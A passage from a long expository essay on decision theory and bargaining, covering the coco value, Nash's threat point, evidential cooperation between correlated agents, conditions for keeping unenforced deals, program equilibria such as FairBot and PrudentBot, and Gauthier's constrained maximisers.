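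In the transfer game, the shared part is worth $2 to each player. In the opposed part, Alice keeps her dollar and Bob sends nothing, so neither gains an advantage. The coco value is therefore $2 each, and *x* is again $3.

When both players have the same information, five conditions uniquely determine the coco value. The players must achieve the highest possible total payoff. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value. A player who gets more than the other in every outcome must not end up with less. Giving a player an option that only mixes existing ones must not change the values, and giving a player any new option must not reduce that player's value.

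The coco value assumes that the players can transfer utility, which means that they can pay each other and that a dollar is worth the same to both, however much they already have. Dora and Ed arguably meet this condition, but the whale protector and the cathedral restorer don't unless they find a common currency. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) shows that, for three or more players, the five conditions are inconsistent with a mild condition about players who contribute nothing. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that coincides with the coco value when there are two players, and traces the key idea to Nash's 1953 paper.

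### What happens without a deal?

So far, we have assumed that Alice and Bob both get nothing if they don't sign. In his 1950 paper, Nash considers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, which makes "no cooperation" easy to define. But in the transfer game, Alice can pay her dollar without Bob's agreement, and he can send her money without hers. Their payoffs without a contract therefore depend on whether they would send the money anyway, which depends on their decision theories.

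Two CDT agents would send nothing, so their disagreement point is (0, 0). Treutlein suggests that the Nash equilibrium is what players would plausibly choose "absent any dependencies between players", but correlated EDT agents have such dependencies. Suppose that, without a contract, there is a 50% chance that Alice pays and Bob sends $2, and that otherwise neither sends anything. Alice then expects to gain 50 cents and Bob $1.50. Together they expect $2, so a contract worth $4 adds only $2. The Nash solution now maximises (*x* − 1.5)(3.5 − *x*), which gives *x* = $2.50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same.

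The payoffs and enforcement are the same, but Alice gets 50 cents less than a CDT agent would in her place because the informal arrangement favours Bob. In general, if Alice expects *a*₀ without a contract and Bob expects *b*₀, both rules set *x* at $3 + (*a*₀ − *b*₀)/2. If the twins were certain to cooperate on some *x* anyway, they would have no use for a contract.

The expectations can also be inconsistent. Suppose Alice thinks they would informally settle on *x* = $4, and Bob thinks *x* = $2. Each expects to gain $3 without signing anything. No contract can give both $3 out of a total of $4, so they refuse every contract, even though they may then fail to cooperate.

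A reputation for cooperating can also hurt an agent. If Bob is a CDT agent and is sure that Alice will pay her dollar with or without a contract, he expects to get $5 without paying anything and will refuse any contract that requires him to send money. Refusing may be a mistake, though. Alice was willing to pay because she thought her choice was linked to his, and his refusal gives her a reason to think it isn't.

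This last point also applies to twins. An EDT agent deciding whether to walk away should consider what she would expect after learning that she had walked away. If Bob reasons as she does, he has probably walked away too. And if they can't agree on *x* when they can talk, they seem less likely to arrive at the same *x* without talking. So the right disagreement point for such agents may be worse than what they would have expected if they had never negotiated. Nobody has worked out how much worse, and Treutlein lists the choice of disagreement point among the open problems.

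### Threats

Nash's 1953 paper derives the disagreement point differently. Each party first chooses a threat, an act it must carry out if they don't reach a deal. They then apply the Nash bargaining solution, with the outcome of the two threats as the disagreement point. Both know this in advance, so each chooses its threat to get the best final deal. In equilibrium, neither party can improve its deal by changing its threat, and the resulting disagreement point is called the threat point.

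Suppose Bob can also spend $1 to destroy $5 worth of Alice's property. If he threatens to do this and Alice threatens to keep her dollar, the threat point is −$5 for Alice and −$1 for Bob. A deal that gives them $4 in total improves on this by $10, which they split equally. Alice ends up with zero and Bob with $4, so *x* is $1. Bob never destroys anything, but his ability to do so gets him everything that Alice would have gained. If he could destroy $7 worth for the same price, *x* would be zero, and Alice would pay her dollar and get nothing back.

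When utility is transferable, each party gets half of the available total, plus or minus half of the difference between their payoffs at the threat point. Bob's threat therefore helps him only if it hurts Alice more than it hurts him. A threat that cost both of them $5 would leave *x* at $3. The opposed part of the coco value is this same contest over the difference in payoffs, and Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value coincides with Nash's solution with threats whenever the players have the same information and can transfer utility. Dora and Ed's best threats are what they would do anyway, since both would sell at the beach if they had no contract, so the $55 looks like an ordinary business deal. Bob, however, would lose money by carrying out his threat.

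An example from Treutlein shows how much threats can matter even without side payments. Two players, Carol and Dan, face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that Dan can also attack. Carol's payoff comes first.

| | Dan cooperates | Dan defects | Dan attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carol cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Carol defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If they would both defect without a contract, the Nash solution is mutual cooperation, and each gets 4. Dan can do better by threatening to attack. When Carol defects, attacking instead of defecting lowers his payoff by 1 and hers by 6, so the threat point is −3 for Carol and 2 for Dan. The Nash solution is then a lottery with a 75% chance that Dan defects while Carol cooperates and a 25% chance that both cooperate. Carol's expected payoff is 2.5 and Dan's is 4.75. Carol would have got 3 from mutual defection, so she is worse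 off than if nobody had offered to enforce a deal.

It is hard to say which of the conditions behind this result is wrong. The condition that gives threats the most influence is that an extra option should never reduce its owner's value. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because more options can increase the total payoff. This makes sense if the option is a new place to sell hot dogs, but the condition also forbids the arbitrator to penalize a player for being able to burn down somebody's stall.

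Using the threat point to predict the deal assumes that the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats. A court that enforces contracts won't usually enforce a promise to attack someone if talks fail. Without such a commitment, a CDT agent in Dan's position would not attack, because by then attacking would only lose him a point. Treutlein raises this problem for bargaining between humans, and adds that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, in which case one shouldn't measure the gains from a deal against a threat. Researchers have since proposed bargaining solutions that resist threats.

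Whether refusing is rational depends partly on the decision theory. If Dan has already bound himself to attack, a CDT agent in Carol's position will sign, since 2.5 is better than −3. A UDT agent would follow the policy that looked best before Dan bound himself. If Dan can predict her policy and would not threaten someone who refuses, refusing is best and she never faces the threat. If he can't predict it, or would threaten her anyway, she may end up with −3 by refusing.

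## Which deals would they keep without enforcement?

Without an escrow agent, Alice and Bob can still talk and agree on some *x*, but each then chooses privately, and neither is penalized for breaking the agreement. Bob has a selfish reason to send the money only if, by his own estimate, doing so raises the probability that Alice pays her dollar. Finnveden turns this into a test that each player can apply to a proposed deal. The test rules out most of the deals they would have signed with an escrow agent, often including the $3 deal given by the bargaining solutions.

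### The condition for keeping a deal

Alice's perceived influence over Bob is the probability that he keeps the deal if she keeps it, minus the probability that he keeps it if she does nothing. If she puts these at 75% and 25%, her perceived influence is 0.5. EDT and FDT agents calculate these probabilities differently. If Alice is a CDT agent, the two are always equal, so her perceived influence is zero.

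Write *s* for Alice's influence over Bob and *t* for his influence over her. Suppose keeping the deal costs Alice *c* and brings her *g* if Bob keeps it too. By keeping it, she raises the amount she expects to receive by *s* × *g*, and she pays *c* for certain. She therefore keeps the deal if

*s* × *g* > *c*.

If the deal costs Bob *d* and brings him *h*, he keeps it if *t* × *h* > *d*.

Alice will pay only if she thinks Bob's choice is correlated with hers, no matter how likely he is to keep the deal overall. If she were certain that he would send the money whatever she did, her influence would be zero and she would keep her dollar.

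In the symmetric game where each player can pay $1 to give the other $3, paying is worth 50 cents more than not paying when influence is 0.5, and it is the better choice whenever influence is above one third.

### The transfer game without a contract

In the transfer game, Alice pays $1 and hopes to receive *x*, so she keeps the deal if *s* × *x* is more than 1. Bob pays *x* and hopes to receive $5, so he keeps it if 5 × *t* is more than *x*. Both keep it when

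1/*s* < *x* < 5*t*.

| Alice's influence | Bob's influence | Values of *x* that both would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1 to $5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $1.11 to $1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $2 to $2.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | $3.33 to $4.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | None |
| 0 | Any | None |

With perfect influence on both sides, the range is the same as with a contract. At an influence of 0.5, the range shrinks to 50 cents and no longer includes $3. Bob would expect to gain only an extra $2.50 by keeping a $3 deal, so he would do better to break it. A CDT agent keeps no deal, whatever the other player believes.

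The players still have to choose a value within the range. Finnveden suggests that with influences of 0.5 they might equalise their expected gains, which gives *x* = $2.33. Each then expects to be 17 cents better off than if it broke the deal. Maximising the product of the expected gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, gives $2.25 instead, with expected gains of 12.5 cents for Alice and 25 cents for Bob. As before, only the equal-gains figure depends on measuring both players' gains in the same unit. It is unclear whether either figure would stand out to both players.

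These gains look small because they are relative to breaking the deal. If both players keep the deal at $2.33, Alice ends up $1.33 ahead and Bob $2.67 ahead.

The table also shows that players who perceive more influence get worse deals. An Alice with an influence of 0.9 will keep a deal that pays her barely more than $1, and a Bob with an influence of 0.3 won't send more than $1.50. Each therefore has a reason to claim less influence than they perceive. But if one twin bluffs, the other probably will too. If both perceive an influence of 0.5 but claim 0.4, Alice will insist on more than $2.50 and Bob will refuse to send more than $2, so they will lose a deal that both would have kept.

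### When does any deal exist?

Finnveden derives a general condition for cases in which one player can scale its help up or down. Suppose Bob can multiply both his cost and Alice's benefit by any positive number *k*. The two conditions become

*s* × *k* × *g* > *c* and *t* × *h* > *k* × *d*.

The first requires *k* to be larger than *c*/(*s* × *g*), and the second requires it to be smaller than (*t* × *h*)/*d*. Some *k* satisfies both exactly when the lower limit is below the upper one, which means that

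*s* × *t* × *g* × *h* > *c* × *d*.

In words, the product of the two influences and the two gains must exceed the product of the two costs. The same condition applies if Alice is the one who can scale her help. It doesn't depend on the units each player uses, because each player's gain and cost are on opposite sides of the inequality. The whale protector and the cathedral restorer could therefore tell whether they have a deal without agreeing on an exchange rate.

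In the transfer game, Alice turns $1 into $5 and Bob sends money one for one, so the product of their influences on each other must exceed one fifth for both to keep the deal. If the influences are equal, each must be above about 0.45, which means expecting the other player to match one's choice about 72% of the time. The twin prisoner's dilemma with million-dollar prizes needed an influence of only 0.001, so an influence that is more than enough in that game can be too small in this one.

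The condition is not sufficient if neither player can scale its help. Suppose Bob can send only $1 or $4. With influences of 0.5, the product condition still holds, but neither amount is between $2 and $2.50. He could get around this by using a randomising device to send $4 with a 56% chance.

Both players also have to agree on what counts as doing nothing. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) describes a similar game in which one player can pay $1 to give the other $10, and the other can send back any sum. It then adds a third option, in which the second player gets $1 at no cost to anyone. If that option is the default, cooperation is worth $9 to the second player instead of $10, so with an influence of 0.5 they would send back up to $4.50 instead of $5.

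### What talking changes

Before Alice and Bob talk, Alice paying her dollar might be evidence that Bob will send something, but she has to guess how much. Talking lets them settle on a value of *x*, and keeping that deal is then an action both can choose.

A conversation can also reveal how the other player reasons. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with an influence of 0.4, which is too low for a deal, and then compare how they would approach a few unrelated puzzles. There is a 50% chance they find that they think alike. This would raise both influences to 0.8, and they would keep any deal between $1.25 and $4. Otherwise, they find that they think differently, and both influences fall to zero. They would then keep no deal, and neither would waste any money. Their average influence is still 0.4, but they can now cooperate half the time.

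Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that this holds more widely. Evidence about how similar two agents are can raise or lower their influence, but they can't predict which. If they will interpret the evidence the same way, they will gather it as long as doing so takes few resources and could change whether a deal is worthwhile. Finnveden assumes that nothing one agent does affects what the other observes about it. This assumption fits better when Alice reads about how Bob was designed than when she talks to him, since a CDT agent who wanted her dollar would also tell her that he reasons just as she does.

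Evidence about what the other player has actually chosen works differently. If Bob proves that he has already sent $2.25, Alice will get it whether or not she pays, so she no longer has any influence over his choice, and an ordinary EDT agent in her place keeps the dollar. The same happens if she understands Bob well enough to work out what he will do. Nguyen and Aldred raise this possibility for distant superintelligences that already know everything about us, because our actions would be fixed from their point of view. They suggest that updatelessness might help. For instance, a UDT agent could still pay after seeing Bob's money.

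Differences in what the players know can also make their influences unequal, even if neither player makes a mistake. In one of Finnveden's examples, three players sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the player on their right. Before choosing, each usually learns whether that player has paid, so they have little influence over that player and more over the player on their left. Similarly, if Bob has good evidence of Alice's plans and she has none of his, she might reasonably have an influence of 0.9 while he has 0.3.

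If an agent can decide in advance how it or a successor will behave, the timing of that decision also affects which deals are kept. Finnveden considers two EDT agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a successor. The successors will then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each builder can choose a program that always defects or an updateless one that would probably act just as the other builder's updateless program does. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob builds the updateless program, and that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. An updateless program would pay, since it would expect to gain $4. But Alice builds the program that defects, because she expects the same from Bob's program either way and saves $1. So an EDT agent wants its successor to keep deals based on the correlations the builder had when building it,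 even if the successor's own correlations are stronger. If the builders could see each other's programs, the updateless one would be much better.

### Can they settle a disagreement about influence?

Suppose that, after talking, Alice thinks both influences are 0.5 and Bob thinks both are 0.3. She won't pay in return for less than $2, and he won't send more than $1.50. Unlike with a disagreement about the weather, they may never find out who was right.

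Influence is hard to verify because it is a difference between two conditional probabilities, and only one of the conditions will come true. If Alice keeps the deal, she can find out whether Bob kept it, but not what he would have done if she had broken it. When the players are programs, there may be no answer to find, since answering would require assuming that Alice's program returned something other than its actual output. Two agents could therefore predict everything they can check equally well and still disagree about influence.

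Such a disagreement can persist. Suppose Alice decides against publicly binding herself to keep any deal at $2.25 because she predicts that Bob would take advantage of it, when in fact he would have reciprocated. Since she never makes the commitment, neither of them learns that her prediction was wrong, and she may make the same mistake with the next person. Explaining herself may not help. If Alice says "I will pay if you promise to", Bob still has to judge what he can infer from this about how she would act if he promised and if he didn't, which is the kind of question they disagree about.

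One proposal is to compare the methods behind the two estimates. Alice and Bob each have rules of thumb for predicting what a program will do, which they apply both to cases that come true and to cases that don't. They could test both sets of rules on many other programs whose outputs they can check, then use the more successful set for the question about influence. A more thorough version would pool all their rules and observations from the start and give more weight to the rules that predict best. This would take more work, but it would also show how each rule performs alongside the others.

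This is better than averaging the two estimates. An average of 0.4 would leave Alice and Bob without a deal, but if the tests supported Alice's methods, they could agree on an amount between $2 and $2.50. However, the proposal assumes that rules that predict actual outputs well are also reliable for conditions that never come true, and no one can test that directly. The players also have to stop improving their rules before they can use them to work out what the other will do, since that would remove the influence they were trying to measure.

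They could instead cooperate at random now and then to get evidence about options they normally avoid, although random defections could disrupt cooperation that was already working. A more hopeful possibility is that very capable agents will end up with similar rules because only a few kinds of rule work well. It's unclear how strong the pressure toward similar rules is, because the agents get feedback on only one of the many conditions they consider.

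### More than two players

With three players, it can make sense for a player to help someone they cannot influence. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol each have buttons that cost $1 to press and send $3 to one of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol has the same over Alice, with no influence in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Bob, the corresponding act for Bob is to send money to Carol, which does nothing for Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol instead, the corresponding act for Bob is to send money to Alice, so she receives an expected $1.50 for her $1. Each player therefore helps the one who can influence them. Nguyen and Aldred reach the same conclusion about a similar circle.

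Alice should therefore find out who can influence her. Suppose each influence of 0.5 reflects an even chance of complete influence or none, and a player can pay 10 cents to learn which it is for any one of the three links. If Alice pays Carol without checking, she expects to gain 50 cents. If she checks her own influence over Bob and pays only when she has it, she expects 15 cents, because Bob will then probably apply the same rule and often send her nothing. If she checks Carol's influence over her and pays only when Carol has it, she expects 90 cents, because Bob, following the same policy, then pays her in exactly the cases where she can influence him.

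A third player can also break the method of looking for a joint plan from which everyone expects to gain. Finnveden shows this with a game for three players, whom we'll call Irene, Jack and Kate:

- Irene's button takes $1 each from her and Kate and gives $3 to Jack.
- Jack's button takes $1 each from him and Kate and gives $3 to Irene.
- Kate's button takes $1 from her and gives $1 each to Irene and Jack.

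They can also send each other money.

| | Irene | Jack | Kate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Irene and Jack press | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| Everyone presses | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

The method would recommend something like everyone pressing and Irene and Jack each sending Kate $2, so that all three end up with $1. But Irene and Jack can get $2 each by cooperating with each other and ignoring Kate. They don't need anything from Kate, and if Irene reasons her way to this plan, Jack probably will too. A three-way deal can't give Irene and Jack that much and also leave Kate at least as well off as if nobody had pressed, because that would take $4 and there is only $3.

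Finnveden therefore thinks that Irene and Jack would probably leave Kate out, unless the game is part of a wider setting in which doing so would hurt them. Kate may still have a reason to press her button. If she expects to lose $2 anyway, and if pressing is evidence that Irene and Jack will each send her 75 cents, she can reduce her loss to $1.50, while they get $2.25 each. But she would have to believe that the other two will cooperate with each other whatever she does and that their generosity to her depends on her choice. Finnveden doesn't know how to build such beliefs into a general method, or whether they would be reasonable.

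The underlying problem is that the method compares cooperating with a baseline where nobody cooperates, an outcome Kate would love. With two players, the problem doesn't arise in this form, because a refusal by either one ends the deal. But even two players might prefer a different way of cooperating to the one on offer, and Finnveden's model doesn't include that option.

### Many Alices and many Bobs

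Finnveden is mainly interested in worlds large enough to contain many agents in each player's position. Suppose Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob, who is far away, wants staples and can make either item for $6. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up.

Two such agents have no deal if each has an influence of 0.1, because the product of their influences and gains (0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6 = 0.06) is less than the product of their losses, which is 1.

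Now suppose that there are vast numbers of paperclip makers like Alice and staple makers like Bob. Each has an influence of 0.1 over every agent of the other kind and 0.2 over every agent of its own kind. If Alice keeps the deal, other paperclip makers become more likely to keep it too, and each of them gives up a paperclip that she would have liked to exist. Her own paperclip is a negligible part of the total cost. Write *u* for her influence over her own kind and *v* for Bob's influence over his. The condition becomes

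*s* × *t* × *g* × *h* > *u* × *v* × *c* × *d*.

The left side is still 0.06, but the right side is now 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so a deal exists. If the two groups are equally large, both would keep a deal in which every staple maker makes between two and three paperclips for each one that a paperclip maker gives up.

The two-player condition is a special case in which each agent has complete influence over its own act and is the only one of its kind. In a large world, only the ratios between influences matter. Halving every influence in the example would halve the expected benefits and losses and leave the same deals available. The sizes of the groups also cancel out, because a smaller group can offer more per head. But the players need to agree on those sizes, and they might not, because each may take its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common.

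A small influence over many agents can have a predictable overall effect. Nguyen and Aldred point out that an influence of 0.1 might mean a 10% chance of swaying each agent. If those chances are fairly independent, Alice can be almost certain that she sways about a tenth of the agents. The effect would be a gamble only if she swayed either all of them or none.

### Do agents with different values correlate?

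In the example, Alice has half as much influence over staple makers as over paperclip makers. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which the gap is plausibly much larger, because we should expect agents to correlate far more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL gives humans or early AIs any practical guidance.

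A wider gap means that a deal needs much larger gains. If each side had a tenth as much influence over the other as over its own kind, the product of what the two sides gain would have to be more than 100 times the product of what they give up. For Alice and Bob it is only six times as large, so they would have no deal.

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives one reason to expect a large gap. Two animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor, and only occasionally because separate lineages evolved the same features. Likewise, two agents whose decisions are linked probably have similar genes, experiences or designs, and these also shape what they value. Alice's decisions after lunch are much more likely to be linked to her decisions before lunch than to those of a stranger elsewhere in the universe who accepts the same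 decision theory. Buhler thinks even the link between her own decisions is fragile, since her beliefs may depend on her mood or on who explained the argument to her. Anyone who tries to help agents with other values is then more likely to give something up for no return than to gain from trade. Buhler, who wrote this in 2023, warns that it may overstate the case and considers DiGiovanni's version better.

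Nguyen and Aldred reply that agents can have very different values and options and still face the same abstract choice. Each can commit to doing its best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone it cooperates with in this way. They think this commitment is natural enough for many agents to consider, that agents can make it, and that they are all in reasonably similar positions when deciding whether to. If so, it doesn't matter that one makes staples and another makes paperclips. Finnveden makes a similar point about the decision to look for joint plans, since the argument for doing so doesn't depend on any agent's particular situation.

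A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's essay doubts that agents can make such a commitment. Intending to help others later doesn't make one's future self do it. That future self will face a concrete choice between its own values and other people's, and its decision will be evidence mainly about agents facing a similar choice. A person could try to bind their future self, for instance by spending time among people with different values, but the more specific the method, the fewer agents elsewhere are deciding whether to use it. This objection seems stronger against humans, who can't bind themselves very well, than against an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure.

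The dispute matters less for the transfer game than for large worlds. Buhler's argument is about strangers and allows for exceptions, and two copies of one program with different goals would share an origin but not values. The transfer game also has no other Alices whose losses Alice has to count, so her influence over Bob doesn't need to be as strong as her influence over agents like herself. But different goals could still lead the copies to reason differently about the deal, which would weaken their influence on each other. If that influence is equal in both directions, they would no longer keep the deal once it fell below 0.45.

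## Can agents with different decision theories cooperate at all?

Suppose Bob is a CDT agent and Alice follows one of the noncausal theories. They agree that Alice will pay her dollar and Bob will send $3. Once they separate, nothing Bob does can affect whether Alice pays, so he keeps his money. Alice can work this out, and paying would only cost her a dollar, so she doesn't pay either. Both get nothing instead of gaining $2 each.

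The deal fails even if Bob meant what he said, because he will choose again when the time comes. Alice's willingness to cooperate with a twin doesn't save the deal either, because Bob keeps his money whatever she decides. Her paying is therefore no evidence that he will send anything, and her perceived influence over him is zero. The deal also fails if they swap theories.

To cooperate, a mixed pair needs something else that makes one player's act depend on the other's.

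### Moving in turn and meeting again

Letting the second player see what the first has done leaves the second player with the same temptation to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this sequential version of the game to David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if they helped each other, but the farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. The other farmer foresees this, so they work alone and both lose their harvests.

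In a mixed pair, it matters who goes first. If Alice pays first, Bob, who uses CDT, keeps everything. If Bob goes first, he has a reason to send money, since doing so might cause Alice to pay. But Alice has to be willing to pay once she has his money, and an ordinary EDT agent isn't. A UDT agent pays if a policy of paying looked best before Bob moved, which depends on how well he can predict her.

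Suppose Bob judges correctly with probability *r* whether Alice would pay in return, and sends *x* only if he thinks she would. Alice earns *r* × (*x* − 1) on average if her policy is to pay, and (1 − *r*) × *x* if her policy is to keep her dollar, since she sometimes fools him. If Bob initially thinks the two policies equally likely, he expects to receive 5*r* dollars from an Alice who looks reliable, so he will send her anything less than that. When he is right 80% of the time, both would accept any *x* between $1.33 and $4. When he is right 60% of the time or less, no value of *x* is acceptable to both.

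Even if Bob predicts Alice perfectly, his position is weak. Alice could adopt a policy of paying only if he sends at least $4.99, and he would comply because he would still gain a cent. He could avoid this by committing to a low offer before she chooses her policy, but then each of them has a reason to commit first.

Bob also has a causal reason to keep his word if he expects to deal with Alice again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that they stop dealing for good once either breaks a promise. Bob expects a total of (5 − *x*)/(1 − *w*) if he always keeps the deal, and gets $5 once if he breaks it now. He therefore keeps it if *x* is less than 5*w*, and by the same reasoning Alice keeps it if *x* is more than 1/*w*. These limits are the same as for one-shot twins who each have an influence of *w*. With an even chance of another round, two CDT agents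 would keep any deal between $2 and $2.50.

This cooperation breaks down if both know which round is the last. Bob will cheat in that round whatever happens earlier, so he has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But the argument only works if the players are very sure about each other. The encyclopedia describes results where players cooperate until near the end because there is a small chance that one of them returns whatever treatment it receives. A CDT agent facing a noncausal partner might well have such doubts.

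A CDT agent might also care about its partner. Each $1 Alice gives up becomes $5 for Bob, so she will pay without any deal if she values a dollar for Bob at more than 20 cents of her own. Bob's transfers don't create any extra money, so he would send money out of kindness alone only if he valued a dollar for Alice more than a dollar of his own.

### Predicting each other

Agents who reason differently may still predict each other well. Suppose Bob is now an EDT agent and Alice an FDT agent, and his policy is to send money only if he predicts that she will pay. Her choice is then linked to his prediction, and so to whether he sends the money. This resembles ordinary trade, where a baker hands over bread only because the customer will pay.

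This kind of influence adds to any that comes from the agents reasoning alike. If similarity gives Alice an influence of 0.2 and Bob's prediction gives her another 0.3, her total is 0.5, and she will pay if she stands to get more than $2 in return. The two sources are hard to separate in practice because people often predict what others will do by asking what they would do themselves.

Prediction doesn't help if Bob is a CDT agent. If he predicts that Alice will pay, he does best by keeping his money, so he doesn't follow a policy of returning cooperation. If Alice predicts him instead, he can't change her prediction by sending money now, so he ignores her prediction when he decides.

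One odd exception is when Alice predicts Bob by running an exact simulation of him, and Bob can't tell whether he is the simulation. Sending money causes Alice to pay the real Bob $5 if he is the simulation, and costs him *x* if he isn't. If he cares about what the real Bob receives, he will send up to $5 when he thinks the two are equally likely, but only up to $1.67 when he thinks there is a 25% chance that he is the simulation. Alice also needs a reason to pay after watching the simulation send the money, which a UDT agent could have but an ordinary EDT agent wouldn't.

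### Strategies that respond to strategies

In the last few cases, one player responds to the other's act, or to a prediction of it. Players could also respond to each other's whole strategy. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) models a conversation that sometimes reveals a player's true strategy. Each player first chooses a strategy and can't change it afterwards. They then talk, and each either learns the other's strategy, with probability *p*, or learns nothing. False signals are impossible, unlike in the "cheap talk" of ordinary game theory.

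In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Besides plain cooperation and defection, players can choose "nice", which means cooperating only after learning that the other player also chose nice. If players always learn each other's strategies, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Nice |
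|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Nice** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Nice never does worse than either of the other strategies, and it does better than both when the opponent is also nice. Two nice players are in a Nash equilibrium even though they play the game only once.

The signals don't have to be reliable. If each player has an independent chance *p* of reading the other, two nice players expect 1 + 2*p* points each, while someone who defects against a nice player gets 1, so nice is the better choice at any *p* above zero. But at *p* = 0.5 both players cooperate only a quarter of the time, because each defects when it fails to read the other. A more trusting strategy would cooperate unless it detected a different strategy. Two players using it would always cooperate and get 3 points each. A defector who met one would expect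 4 − 3*p* points, which is less than 3 once *p* exceeds one third.

Bachi and colleagues also prove that, when players always learn each other's strategies, they can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. In the transfer game, this covers every *x* from $1 to $5. If Alice and Bob could read each other's strategies, they would be able to keep any of these deals, but they would still need a way to choose one.

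Computer programs offer a more exact version of the same idea, in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it moves. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. It can't be exploited, but two versions of it written slightly differently would defect against each other. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

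In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

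Write A for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof then goes as follows:

1. By design, if B is provable then A is true, and if A is provable then B is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true. The formal system can prove this itself, because it can check how the programs work.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
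4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different formal systems. As long as the arithmetic is sound, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its main weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that would cooperate with anyone, even though it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to defining the best program of this kind.

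None of these programs checks which decision theory its opponent's author follows. A FairBot needs only a proof of what the other program will do. In the transfer game, Alice could submit "pay if there is a proof that Bob's program sends at least $2", and Bob could submit "send $2.50 if there is a proof that Alice's program pays". By the same argument as for the FairBots, Alice's program pays and Bob's sends $2.50. If Alice's program required $3 instead, neither proof would exist, and both programs would send nothing.

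### Binding oneself in advance

A CDT agent can take part in both of these models. Bob chooses "nice" or submits a FairBot before the other side responds, and his choice helps to cause the response, so he has an ordinary causal reason to make it. He couldn't get the same result by playing the game himself, because a CDT agent who decides at the last moment always defects, and a FairBot that could read his reasoning would defect too.

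The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that agents whose intentions are visible may be better off if they can form irrevocable "action protocols" than if they act on whatever intentions they have at the time. Without such a protocol, a partner who sees an agent's intention has little reason to rely on it, because the agent may still gain by dropping it.

Bob's commitment is useful only if it depends on what Alice does and she can verify it before she chooses. If he bound himself to send $3 no matter what, she would keep her dollar.

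Whether a CDT agent binds himself also depends on timing. Suppose Alice examines Bob, a CDT agent, on Monday and they both make their transfers on Friday. If he can bind himself on Sunday, the day before the examination, he will, because this causes her to pay. On Tuesday he won't, because she has already formed her opinion and binding himself would only cost him money. This holds even if Alice predicted very accurately on Monday what he would do on Tuesday. A UDT agent would take her prediction into account, but a CDT agent regards it as part of the past.

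A CDT agent who can rewrite himself becomes only partly like a UDT agent. If Bob could rewrite himself on Sunday, he would choose to keep deals with anybody who examines him from then on, but still cheat anybody who had finished examining him earlier. He therefore cooperates with Alice only if he can rewrite himself before she examines him.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Few people can submit a program or use a machine to bind themselves, but people can develop a character that others come to know. David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" always picks the act that best serves her own interests, much like the CDT agents here. A "constrained maximiser" will carry out her part of a joint plan if the plan is better for her than everyone acting separately, if it gives her a roughly fair share, and if she expects to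 gain from it given who her partner is.

Gauthier measures fairness by the share of its greatest possible gain that each party gives up, and picks the plan that makes the largest share as small as possible. In an ordinary two-player bargaining problem, this plan is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so the fair deal in the transfer game is *x* = $3. A constrained Alice will make that deal with a constrained Bob. She will turn down an offer of $1.10, and she won't pay anything to a Bob she believes is a straightforward maximiser. Unlike an ordinary EDT agent, she will also pay after he has sent the money.

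In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sums up the case for being such a person: it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can get in practice when dealing with others who have it, and once one has acquired it, it is rational to act on it.

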